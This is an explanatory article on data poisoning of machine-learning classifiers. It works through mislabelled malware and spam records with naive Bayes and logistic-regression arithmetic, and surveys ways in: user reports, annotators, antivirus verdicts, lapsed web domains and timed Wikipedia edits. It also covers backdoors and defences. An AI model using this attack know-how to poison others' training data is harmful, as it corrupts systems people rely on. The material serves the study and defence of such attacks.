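# Data poisoning with a small share of mislabelled training examples

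## What it means to poison a training set

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that training produces the fault they want, without tampering with the finished model or its code. Wrong labels are often enough. For example, if a security company trains a malware detector on data that includes malicious programs labelled as harmless, the detector can learn to ignore a telltale sign of malware, and its scores on ordinary test data may hardly change.

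*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a trained model. A poisoner puts in most of the effort once, before anyone uses the model, instead of disguising each input separately.

### Fitting a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In supervised learning, developers collect examples instead of writing the sorting rule by hand. Each example pairs a list of features, *x*, with a label, *y*. The features are numbers that describe the input, such as the size of a file or whether a program opens a network connection, and the label names the input's class. A training algorithm then searches for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features.

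Suppose a malware detector is trained on 100,000 records, each describing one program. Of these, 90,000 are labelled benign and 10,000 malicious. One feature records whether the program contains a certain pattern, P, which occurs in 200 of the malicious records and 10 of the benign ones. About 95% of the records with P are therefore labelled malicious, compared with 10% of all records, so a detector trained on this data should treat P as strong evidence that a program is malicious.

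A linear classifier, one of the simplest detectors, gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features present to a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the program is malicious. A large positive weight on P means that P's presence raises the probability. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters, written θ. A neural network has far more parameters, arranged in layers, but developers fit it on the same principle.

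That principle is to make a loss small. The loss, ℓ, is a number for how badly the model does on one example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the label is malicious and the model puts the probability of malice at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the model puts it at 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total:

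θ\* = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) includes a second term in the sum, a penalty on complicated rules, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to make the total small for a neural network. The algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, computes which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, takes a short step that way, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Every example therefore pulls the parameters in a direction set by its label, and the algorithm never checks whether that label is correct.

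*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how developers usually check a model. They alternate training with validation until the model performs as required, then measure its final performance on a test set. The validation set is labelled data that developers keep out of training and use to choose between versions of a model. The test set has to be independent of the training data, or the measurement means little. Both checks rely on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that the training data and the data the model later receives come from the same distribution. An attacker who supplies some of the training data can break that assumption.

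### Adding examples, changing labels

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the attack a compact form. There is a clean training set D of n examples. The attacker adds a set Dₚ of m examples. The training algorithm, which has no means of telling them apart, minimises the loss on the union of D and Dₚ:

θₚ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ over D + Σ ℓ over Dₚ

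The poisoned share is m/(n + m). Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 records of malicious programs that contain P, labelled benign, to the detector's original 100,000 training records. The share is 1,000/101,000, or 0.99%. P now occurs in 1,210 records, 200 labelled malicious and 1,010 labelled benign, so training gives P less weight.

Some papers measure the poisoned share against the clean data rather than the final training set. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) does this, with an attacker who adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones. By that count, the attack on the detector is 1% poison rather than 0.99%. The gap widens for larger attacks, and 30% poison by the same count is 23% of the final training set.

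Their attacker may add points but not change existing ones, because systems constantly collect new product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, whereas altering stored data would first require a break-in. An attacker who does get in needs fewer poisoned records. Suppose they relabel as benign the 200 malicious records that contain P. The training set still holds 100,000 records and only 0.2% are poisoned, but no record containing P is still labelled malicious. An attacker who can only add records has to add enough benign-labelled ones containing P to outweigh those 200. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call attacks that change labels but not features label-flip poisoning.

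In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example is correctly labelled, and its content causes the harm. Barreno and colleagues give a toy example. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only which words appear can't distinguish the two. After training on the harmless message, correctly labelled as ordinary mail, the filter is more likely to let the pitch through.

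Clean-label attacks suit settings in which someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and its label comes from antivirus signatures. They add that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels. An attacker who doesn't assign the labels can still cause false ones. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to malicious files until antivirus engines labelled them benign.

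Whether a label is true matters to someone inspecting the data, because checking labels can catch only false ones, but it does not affect the training algorithm. If the attacker had copied P into 1,000 harmless programs, the label "benign" would have been true of each, and the counts for P would have been the same.

### What the attacker wants

Jagielski and colleagues describe an attacker's aim by the inputs on which the model should fail and those on which it should keep working. Four aims recur in the literature.

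An attacker may want to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. How much poison this takes depends heavily on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear classifiers protected by a defence that discarded outlying points and was, unrealistically, given the true centre of each class. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison still raised the test error from 12% to 23%. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. They attribute the review data's vulnerability to its many dimensions and many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more options.

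An attacker may instead want the model to fail on one particular input, or on a few chosen in advance, such as a specific file or face. The method is simple if the attacker controls the labels. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, the attacker inserts several poisoned samples with the desired label, and the model learns it. Much of the research on this aim therefore deals with the harder clean-label version, in which the attacker cannot control the labels.

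Subgroup attacks are broader than attacks on a single input but narrower than sabotage of the model's overall performance. The attacker wants the model to fail on a whole natural group of inputs, including members the attacker has never seen, and to work normally on everything else. Jagielski and colleagues define such a group as a set of inputs that are close together by some measure of distance. With 126 poisoned points, they raised the error on one group of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to 74%, while accuracy outside the group stayed close to that of a clean model.

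The last aim is to install a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples, gives those examples a label of their choice, and later adds the same trigger to any input they want the model to give that label. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate this with a road-sign classifier that reads a stop sign correctly, but reads it as a speed limit of 100 when someone sticks a yellow note on it. Backdoors require more access than the other aims, because the attacker must reach both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

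The attack on the malware detector is a subgroup attack on malicious programs that contain P. P was already in those programs and was evidence that they were malicious, so it only slightly resembles a backdoor trigger. Unlike a backdoor, which teaches the model a new association, this attack weakens a correct one. The distinction would be less clear if the attacker began copying P into other malware to get it past the detector.

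Security researchers also classify attacks by the type of error they exploit. A false negative is a malicious input that the classifier passes as benign, and a false positive is a benign input that it blocks. Barreno and colleagues call attacks that exploit false negatives integrity attacks, and those that work through false positives availability attacks. Later authors mostly use "availability" for attacks that reduce overall accuracy. The attacker who adds P records wants false negatives, while an unscrupulous merchant might want false positives so that a filter blocks a competitor's traffic.

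### Two measures

Most of these attackers want the model to keep working for everyone else, so describing the result takes two measures. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on correctly labelled inputs that the attacker has not touched. Jagielski and colleagues use a similar pair, target damage and collateral damage. The two measures become one only for outright sabotage, and Vassilev and colleagues note that this usually makes such attacks detectable from standard performance metrics.

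Yang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets and used 13 antivirus engines to stand in for a public labelling service. After training on the poisoned data, eight kinds of detector misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average. On clean data, the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of malware caught, dropped by at most 0.15 percentage points. Poison made up 0.06% of the data per target, so an attacker with many targets would have to poison many times that share.

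Figures like these also depend on how much the attacker knows, and a low poisoned share is more alarming when the attacker knows little. Steinhardt and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the clean data and the training algorithm, on the principle that security should not depend on secrecy. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who does not have the training data but does have a separate sample from the same distribution. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and can only submit files and read the antivirus verdicts.

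### A short history

Computer security researchers were the first to study data poisoning. In 2006 James Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a system that automatically generated signatures for computer worms. Their attacker put a spurious feature into every malicious training sample and then left it out of the real worm, so a signature that required the feature missed the worm. Roberto Perdisci and colleagues misled the same system that year with fake network traffic. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter, by feeding it spam full of words from ordinary mail until it began to block ordinary mail. Cinà and colleagues describe the early attacks as heuristics, each built for one application, with no common mathematics. In 2012 researchers introduced a common formulation, treating poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another, in which the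 attacker chooses the examples that will most harm the model trained on them. Battista Biggio and colleagues used this approach against support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Attacks on neural networks followed in 2017. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed how to make a model fail on chosen inputs, and Tianyu Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which used a small patch in corrupted training images to plant a backdoor in image classifiers.

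### Chosen errors and random ones

Labels are often wrong even without an attacker, because annotators get tired, instructions are vague, or automatic labelling makes mistakes. Berghoff and colleagues cite estimates that as many as 30% of the labels in a data set may be wrong by accident. This raises the question of why it should matter if an attacker mislabels another 1%.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which records they fall on. If 1,000 of the detector's 100,000 original labels are wrong at random, only about two of those errors will fall on records that contain P, and the count for P will shift from 200 malicious and 10 benign to roughly 198 and 12. Even if 30,000 labels flip at random, the records with P will still be about 143 malicious and 67 benign. The attacker's 1,000 wrong labels are all on records with P, where benign labels then outnumber malicious ones by five to one.

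In this example the choice of records is obvious because the attacker knows which feature to discredit, but in general it is hard. Cinà and colleagues report a result by Han Xiao and colleagues showing that random flips can do far less damage than the best possible selection, but that finding this selection is an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for such problems, so attackers use approximations.

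As Barreno and colleagues recount, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a much older theorem in 1993 about an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples. In general, the attacker can prevent a learner from keeping its error rate at or below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a permitted error of 1%, the threshold is 0.99%, the poisoned share in the example. This is a worst case over all learning problems, and on many real data sets the attacker would need a larger share. But the theorem concerns error over all inputs, and an attacker who wants the detector to disregard P needs to cause far less error than that. Malicious programs with P are 0.2% of the clean records, so a detector could miss every one of them and still keep its overall error under 1%.

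## How mislabelled examples get into training data

The attacker in the malware example needs to get 1,000 wrong labels into someone else's training set. Many training sets are too big for their owners to label by hand, so developers take labels from users, contractors, other software or the web. An attacker who can influence one of those sources can influence the training set without breaking into the developer's servers.

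### Reports from users

Spam filters learn partly from their users. When someone marks a message in the spam folder as "not spam", that report can become a training label. An attacker can therefore mislabel spam through user accounts, but needs enough of them to have an effect despite everyone else's reports.

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by mislabelling emails. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's experience, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked massive amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Vassilev and colleagues put the volume of such campaigns in the millions of emails. Bursztein calls them attempts and gives no figure for their effect on the filter, so they are good evidence that attackers consider poisoning worthwhile,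 but weak evidence that it works.

Other attackers use feedback to get harmless content penalized. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post about using Google's systems to harm a competitor.

The main control is to cap how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, or to give each further report from the same source less weight. A cap makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Bursztein notes that such limits, now common across the industry, have helped create a busy market in fake accounts and addresses. After training, Google's engineers can also run the new filter beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much the results differ, and they can refuse to release a filter that fails on a hand-picked set of known attacks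 and normal messages.

### Hired annotators

Companies also pay annotators to label data. The company usually chooses the examples, and the annotator assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over data and control over labels as separate capabilities, and a dishonest annotator usually controls only the labels.

Relabelling existing records can be more valuable to an attacker than adding new ones, since relabelling the 200 malicious records that contain P takes far fewer poisoned records than outweighing them. But a malicious annotator can only relabel the records they receive. If the company spreads the work at random over 100 people, each will see about two of the 200. The attacker would have to recruit many annotators, break into many accounts or gain access to the system that assigns the work. The company can make this harder by giving the same item to two people and comparing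 their answers.

None of the real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list came through annotators, so concern about them rests more on reasoning than on incidents. Official advice does cover insiders. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that whoever revises a data set should sign the revision cryptographically. If a company applies this to labels and later catches a dishonest annotator, it can find and withdraw every label that person set.

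### Labels from other software

Automatic labelling is cheaper than paying people and removes the risk of a dishonest annotator, but an attacker can target the labelling software instead. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tried this on one of its own models, DeepQuarantine. This neural network uses an email's technical headers to determine whether to hold it for a second scan. Its training labels come from the verdicts of Kaspersky's anti-spam system, which also uses the content of the message.

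The researchers imagined an attacker who wanted a rival company's legitimate mail to be quarantined. The attacker can't set labels but could send spam with headers that resemble the rival's, and the system would label it as spam. This is a clean-label attack because the label is correct for the message. It is still misleading as training data because DeepQuarantine uses only the headers. The attack resembles the one on SpamBayes in 2008, in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the filter useless with access to only 1% of the training messages.

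Kaspersky's researchers added imitation headers to the training data in shares of up to 10%. Once the share passed 5%, the model strongly tended to quarantine the rival's mail. Its precision and recall barely changed on test data that contained the same share of poisoned examples.

To make up 5% of a training set of 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million emails, and the researchers expected their monitoring to detect that many. A backdoor reduced the requirement to 0.1%, or about 100,000 messages for a training set of the same size. Its trigger was a date in the headers, chosen so that the model would quarantine the rival's mail on the day of its release.

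The researchers tried to catch such attacks by comparing each new model with its predecessor. Standard statistical tests were of little use because, on large samples, they flagged differences even between two clean models. The researchers instead used the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to check whether scores on legitimate mail had shifted more than they usually do between clean models from different periods. This method detected the attacks that took effect at once, but no test detected those with a trigger date set a year ahead. Kaspersky also recommends limiting how much of the training data a few sources can supply, but concedes that an attacker with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can spread the mail over many addresses.

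### Public submissions and antivirus verdicts

Malware detectors also depend on labels assigned by outside parties. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that a security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, far more than its analysts can examine, so it acquires them from public threat-intelligence platforms. The best known, VirusTotal, scans submissions with more than 70 antivirus engines. An attacker controls the file they submit, but the engines assign its label. Severi and colleagues thought it impossible for an attacker to control several independent engines, so they studied only clean-label attacks.

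In at least one real attack, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues cite this incident from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to disguise malicious programs, then added them to a detector's training set with wrong labels. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of disguised malware that got past the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. But Košťál and Jureček set the wrong labels themselves, which an outside attacker cannot do.

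Yang and colleagues tried to supply that missing step. They collected 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and used their 13 stand-in engines because VirusTotal's query limits ruled out a large experiment there. On average, they got an engine to pass 91% of the malicious files as benign. They could get harmless files flagged as malicious on only 10 of the 13 engines, where they succeeded with 86% of files.

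They then tried to flip the combined verdict of all 13 engines. Their rule counted a file as benign only if every engine passed it, so the attacker had to get malware past all 13 but needed only one engine to flag a harmless program. For each of their 60 targets, they added up to 100 edited near-copies with flipped labels to the training data. They then retrained the eight detectors, which between them used six kinds of features, and tested them on the unedited targets. With the most near-copies added, the average failure rate was 92.08% (96.66% for malicious targets and 87.50% for benign ones).

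At that dose, the poison made up 0.06% of the training set per target and 3.7% for all 60 targets together. The researchers tested models trained with the full 3.7%, but 0.06% is a better guide to how much poison it takes to hide a single program. Smaller doses also worked, though less reliably. With five poisoned files per target, or 0.22% of the data in all, the detectors still misclassified 56% of the targets.

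F1 scores on clean data barely changed, so ordinary testing revealed little of the attack. Yang and colleagues also tried six published defences, most of which look for examples that stand out from the rest. Under the 13-engine labels, the attack still succeeded on 82% to 87% of targets. They attribute this to the edited files' close resemblance to normal ones, which makes the edited files hard for a filter to detect.

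The attack flipped every label in the controlled setting but did less well against the real VirusTotal. The researchers submitted 30 edited harmless programs and 30 edited malicious ones. The harmless programs went from no detections to an average of about 26, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly call a file malicious. The malicious programs fell from about 52 detections to 29, which still clearly marks them as malware. On the real service, an attacker could plausibly get a competitor's software mislabelled. Nobody has shown that an attacker could get malware accepted as benign there, which is the error that would teach a detector to disregard P.

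Developers who take their labels from one engine have less protection. When Microsoft Defender was the only source, the attack's success rate at the highest dose was 97.92%. However, the experiment assumed that the developer would collect the attacker's files. It also targeted 60 known programs, each with its own set of near-copies, which is a narrower aim than discrediting a pattern that many malicious programs share.

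To limit the effect of near-copies, Yang and colleagues propose that developers group similar files and cap how many from each group enter training, or how much weight they carry. The cap would have to be below five files per group, since in their results a cap of five would have let through enough poison to cause the 56% failure rate. They also recommend running a file in isolation or giving it to an analyst whenever engines disagree or its label changes abruptly.

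Delayed relabelling may also help. Antivirus companies keep updating their engines, so a developer who waits and scans a new file again may get a more accurate label. DeepQuarantine applies the same idea to email, holding suspicious messages until new spam rules arrive. However, waiting means the detector learns about new malware later. Yang and colleagues did not test their attack against rescanning or a cap on near-copies, so the benefit of either is uncertain.

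### Scraped web pages

An attacker can mislabel an image on the web by replacing the image and leaving its caption unchanged. Large datasets of captioned images often store web addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption, and everyone who wants the data has to download the images again. The captions were taken from the original web pages and stay fixed in the list, but the images can change. Whoever owns a domain controls what it serves, and an attacker can buy a domain that has lapsed because its owner stopped paying for it.

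Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of buying lapsed domains and replacing their images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images), or the same share of COYO-700M, a similar collection. The researchers bought a few domains for each of ten data sets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

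"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested whether an attacker could poison a model by replacing images while keeping the captions that someone else had written. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time.

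Nobody seems to have poisoned a dataset this way in practice, although doing so has long been possible and cheap. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the collections for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one, which belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. They could not rule out an attack elsewhere.

A content hash closes this path almost completely. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The publisher lists the hash of each image, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the collections adopted hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend the method for web downloads generally. The method also discards many good images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in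 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others, which changes the hash just as sabotage does. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to defeat them.

Many language models learn from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor removes it minutes later. This text has no separate label, so an attacker controls the whole training example. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They don't expect anyone to reach these figures, since Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans vandals, but an attacker would need to poison only a tiny fraction of that number of articles.

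Wikipedia snapshots would be harder to poison if a malicious edit had to stay up longer to be included. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, 89.5% of them would be safe from a malicious edit that editors catch in the average time of two and a half hours. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would work better, because editors reverse about 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Neither method catches an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader. A general crawl of the web may have no moderators, and for this case the researchers can suggest only rough rules, such as trusting a caption if it appears with the same picture on many sites.

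### Records of origin

The NSA recommends measures that apply to every path. Developers should log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it, in a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite. They should also check data before storing it, and strongly consider asking suppliers to certify that it contains nothing known to be compromised. Vassilev and colleagues give similar advice on targeted poisoning, which they call notoriously hard to defend against.

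These measures protect data from tampering after collection, but they don't establish that the original labels were correct. The mislabelled files in Yang and colleagues' experiment would pass all of them. The log would correctly record that the files came from a public platform and that the engines had classified them as benign, and the hashes would match. A supplier could also honestly certify the files, since nobody would yet know they were mislabelled.

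A log of each example's source helps a developer decide how far to trust that example. A developer can't cap the weight of a single source without knowing which examples came from it. Yang and colleagues advise keeping public submissions separate from vetted files for the same reason, and they also advise treating antivirus verdicts as only one piece of evidence about a label. If a developer later traces a failure to one uploader, the log shows what else that uploader sent, so the developer can remove all of it and retrain.

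## How contrary labels reduce the weight of a telling feature

A mislabelled record harms a detector when the training algorithm turns labels into weights. The simplest detectors do this by counting, so arithmetic is enough to calculate how the attacker's 1,000 wrong labels change pattern P's weight.

### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier gives each feature a likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among malicious records divided by its frequency among benign ones. The classifier starts from the overall odds that a record in the training data is malicious, 1 to 9 in the example, and multiplies them by the ratio of every feature it finds in a program. The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if features occurred independently of one another within each class, which they rarely do.

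In the clean data, P occurs in 200 of 10,000 malicious records and 10 of 90,000 benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is

(200/10,000) / (10/90,000) = 180

The attacker adds 1,000 malicious programs that contain P and carry the label "benign". The ratio becomes

(200/10,000) / (1,010/91,000) = 1.8

Most implementations add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios. On the logarithmic scale, P's weight falls from 5.19 to 0.59. For a program with P and no other telling feature, the probability of malice falls from 95.2% to 16.5%. P still counts slightly towards malice, but it no longer outweighs the starting odds.

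*Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) gives a general formula for an attacker who adds only records that contain a chosen pattern and gives them all the same label. Let q be the share of clean records with the pattern that are malicious, t the share of all clean records that contain the pattern, and s the poisoned share. With benign labels on the poison, the new probability is

q′ = q × t(1 − s) / (s + t(1 − s))

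Putting in q = 95.2%, t = 0.21% and s = 0.99% gives 16.5% again. In the formula, the effect of the poisoning depends on the size of s relative to t. A poisoned share of 1% is a tiny part of the whole training set, but it is almost five times the share of clean records that contain P.

P is also vulnerable because it is rare among benign records. The attack raises its count there from 10 to 1,010, which reduces the likelihood ratio by almost the same factor. Suppose the attacker had instead added 1,000 records without P, labelled malicious. P's frequency among malicious records would have fallen from 2% to 1.8%, and its log weight from 5.19 to 5.10. The probability that a record is malicious given P alone would not have changed, because the starting odds would have risen by the same factor as the likelihood ratio fell.

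Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried this weaker kind of attack on a naive Bayes spam filter. He fed the filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, so that every genuine spam word made up a smaller fraction of all spam. He needed 341,700 of these messages, 100 for every genuine spam in the test, to get 101 of the 3,417 genuine spams delivered, and he called the attack impractical. Unlike the attack on P, this one never put an incriminating word into a message labelled legitimate.

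### What the other features do

A detector usually judges a program on several features. Suppose a second feature, Q, occurs in 500 of the malicious records and 450 of the benign ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 10. Before the attack, a program with both P and Q has a 99.5% probability of being malicious. After the attack, if none of the attacker's files contain Q, the probability falls to 67%, so a detector that raises the alarm at 50% still catches the program. The attack makes the detector miss a program only if the program's other features can't make up for the 4.6 in weight that P has lost.

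But the attacker's files are whole programs, so they contain other features too. If half of the 1,000 contain Q, the benign count for Q rises from 450 to 950 and Q's likelihood ratio falls to 4.8. A program with both features then has a 49% probability of being malicious, and the detector narrowly misses it. An attacker who submits real malware therefore weakens, to some degree, the evidence from every feature those files share.

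*Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves a limiting case of this for an attacker who wants a naive Bayes model to judge people by a sensitive attribute, such as group membership. As the number of poisoned samples grows, the likelihood ratio of every other feature approaches 1, while the sensitive attribute's grows without limit. The poison in that proof leaves the two classes equal in size. In the malware example, all the poison goes into the benign class, so with enough added records P's likelihood ratio falls below 1 and the detector treats P as a sign that a program is harmless.

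Naive Bayes stores one frequency per feature and class, so it cannot separate the poison from the rest of a class. In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) attribute the vulnerability of naive Bayes spam filters mainly to this. When they modelled spam as a mixture of two groups, each with its own frequencies, the second group absorbed almost all of the poison and the first stayed nearly unchanged.

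### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that fits all the weights together instead of counting each feature separately, so it can sometimes account for the wrong labels by adjusting other weights.

The model converts its total, z, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With y = 1 for a malicious label and y = 0 for a benign one, the slope of the total loss with respect to P's weight is

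Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ), summed over the records that contain P

Training moves the weight against this slope. A record with P pulls the weight up by 1 − p if it is labelled malicious and down by p if it is labelled benign. Records without P don't affect the sum directly.

In a model whose only feature is P, training on clean data stops when P's weight is 5.21. At that weight, the model gives each of the 210 records with P a 95.2% probability of being malicious. The 200 malicious records each pull the weight up by 0.048 and the ten benign ones each pull it down by 0.952, so the two sides balance at 9.5. The attacker then adds 1,000 records that have P but are labelled benign. The model also gives each of these a 95.2% probability of being malicious, so each pulls the weight down by 0.952. Their combined pull is 952, a hundred times the upward pull from the malicious records.

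As the weight falls, each wrong label pulls it down less and each true one pulls it up more. The two sides balance again at 0.60, where the predicted probability is 16.5%. There, the 200 malicious records each pull the weight up by 0.835 and the 1,010 benign-labelled ones each pull it down by 0.165, for a total of 167 on each side. The result is close to that in naive Bayes, where the weight falls from 5.19 to 0.59.

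Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson (2021), in *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation*, prove a more general version for a single numerical feature X and a slope s. They write the model symmetrically and without a constant. In a very large data set, the best slope is the one for which

p₁E[X₁] − p₀E[X₀] = E[X tanh(sX)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of records with each label, and E[X₁] and E[X₀] are the averages of the feature under those labels. The left side measures how far apart the labelled classes are, and the right side increases with s. Wrong labels that mix the classes reduce the left side, so the fitted slope must also be smaller. The proof assumes that the true classes overlap and that their averages are on opposite sides of zero. It covers changing the labels of existing records, but not adding new records.

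If the chance of an error depends only on a record's true class, the left side always shrinks. Errors that depend on the features can be much worse, as with P, or nearly harmless. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, find that logistic regression can be robust when errors fall mostly on records that are hard to classify. An expert who mislabels a borderline record does little damage, since the model also gives that record a probability near 50%. The attacker's errors affect the fit most because they fall on records to which the model gave a probability near 0% or 100%.

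An attacker can also change the balance without false labels, by deleting or duplicating correctly labelled examples. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes such an attack on a spam filter for text messages, a Bayesian form of logistic regression trained on 979 messages with 48 words as features. The attack aimed to turn a chosen word into a sign of legitimate mail. Most of the changes either deleted spam that contained the word or duplicated legitimate messages that did, which are the changes with the most influence according to the formula for the slope. For the more common of the two words tested, the attack deleted 8 of the 161 spam messages that contained it.

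### Correlated features and regularisation

With many features, logistic regression fits all the weights together to match the labels as well as possible, including the wrong ones. This can protect P's weight. Suppose the attacker made all 1,000 files with the same tool, and the tool left a trace that occurs nowhere else. The model can then fit every label by giving the trace a large negative weight and leaving P's weight near 5.21. Real malware doesn't contain the trace, so the detector still catches it. Naive Bayes would still cut P's weight to 0.59, because it calculates each weight separately.

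A second marker of the same malware can also help the detector. If it occurs in the same 200 malicious records as P but not in the attacker's files, the model can move P's weight to that marker and still catch malware that contains both. If the attacker's files contain both markers, neither of these remedies is available and both markers lose weight. Neural networks have even more freedom, since they learn the features as well as the weights.

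Regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, makes the attack on P easier. Suppose the one-feature model adds five times the square of P's weight to the total loss. The clean weight is then 3.51 instead of 5.21, because 200 records are too few to outweigh the penalty on a very large weight. After the attack, the weight is 0.56 instead of 0.60, so the penalty reduces the correct weight far more than the poisoned one. With the penalty, about 146 added records bring the probability for P alone down to 50%, compared with 190 without it.

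### SpamBayes

Some widely used filters have worked by counting. SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, gives each word w in an email a spam score between 0 and 1. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the formula, which simplifies to:

score(w) = f_spam / (f_spam + f_legit)

Here f_spam is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and f_legit is the share of the legitimate ones that do. The score equals r/(1 + r), where r is the likelihood ratio. SpamBayes then moves the score towards a preset value if few messages contain the word, and combines up to 150 of the most telling scores into one for the whole message. By default, a message with a combined score of up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

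If P were a word and malware were spam, P's score would fall from 0.994 to 0.643. SpamBayes ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so about 1,200 contrary records would make it ignore P.

The best-known attack on SpamBayes raises words' spam scores instead of lowering them. In Nelson and colleagues' design, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary, and the victim correctly labels them as spam. The scores of different words don't affect one another, so each extra word adds to the damage and requires only a longer email. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and five spam ones has a score of 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary emails raises it to 0.68. A common word that occurs in 1,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam ones moves only from 0.33 to 0.37.

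With 1% of the training messages under the attacker's control, the filter raised false alarms on 36% of legitimate mail. The effect on spam was marginal, so the experiment doesn't show that 1% poison lets malicious messages through. Spammers could still benefit if users switched the filter off. The 1% figure also understates the attacker's share of the training text, as Nelson and colleagues point out, because dictionary emails are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

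A narrower attack blocked one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed half of the target's words correctly, sending 100 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 made the filter misclassify 32% of the targets. The scores of the words in the attack emails rose sharply, while the scores of the target's other words fell slightly. Adding contrary records for P differs from merely diluting its class in the same way.

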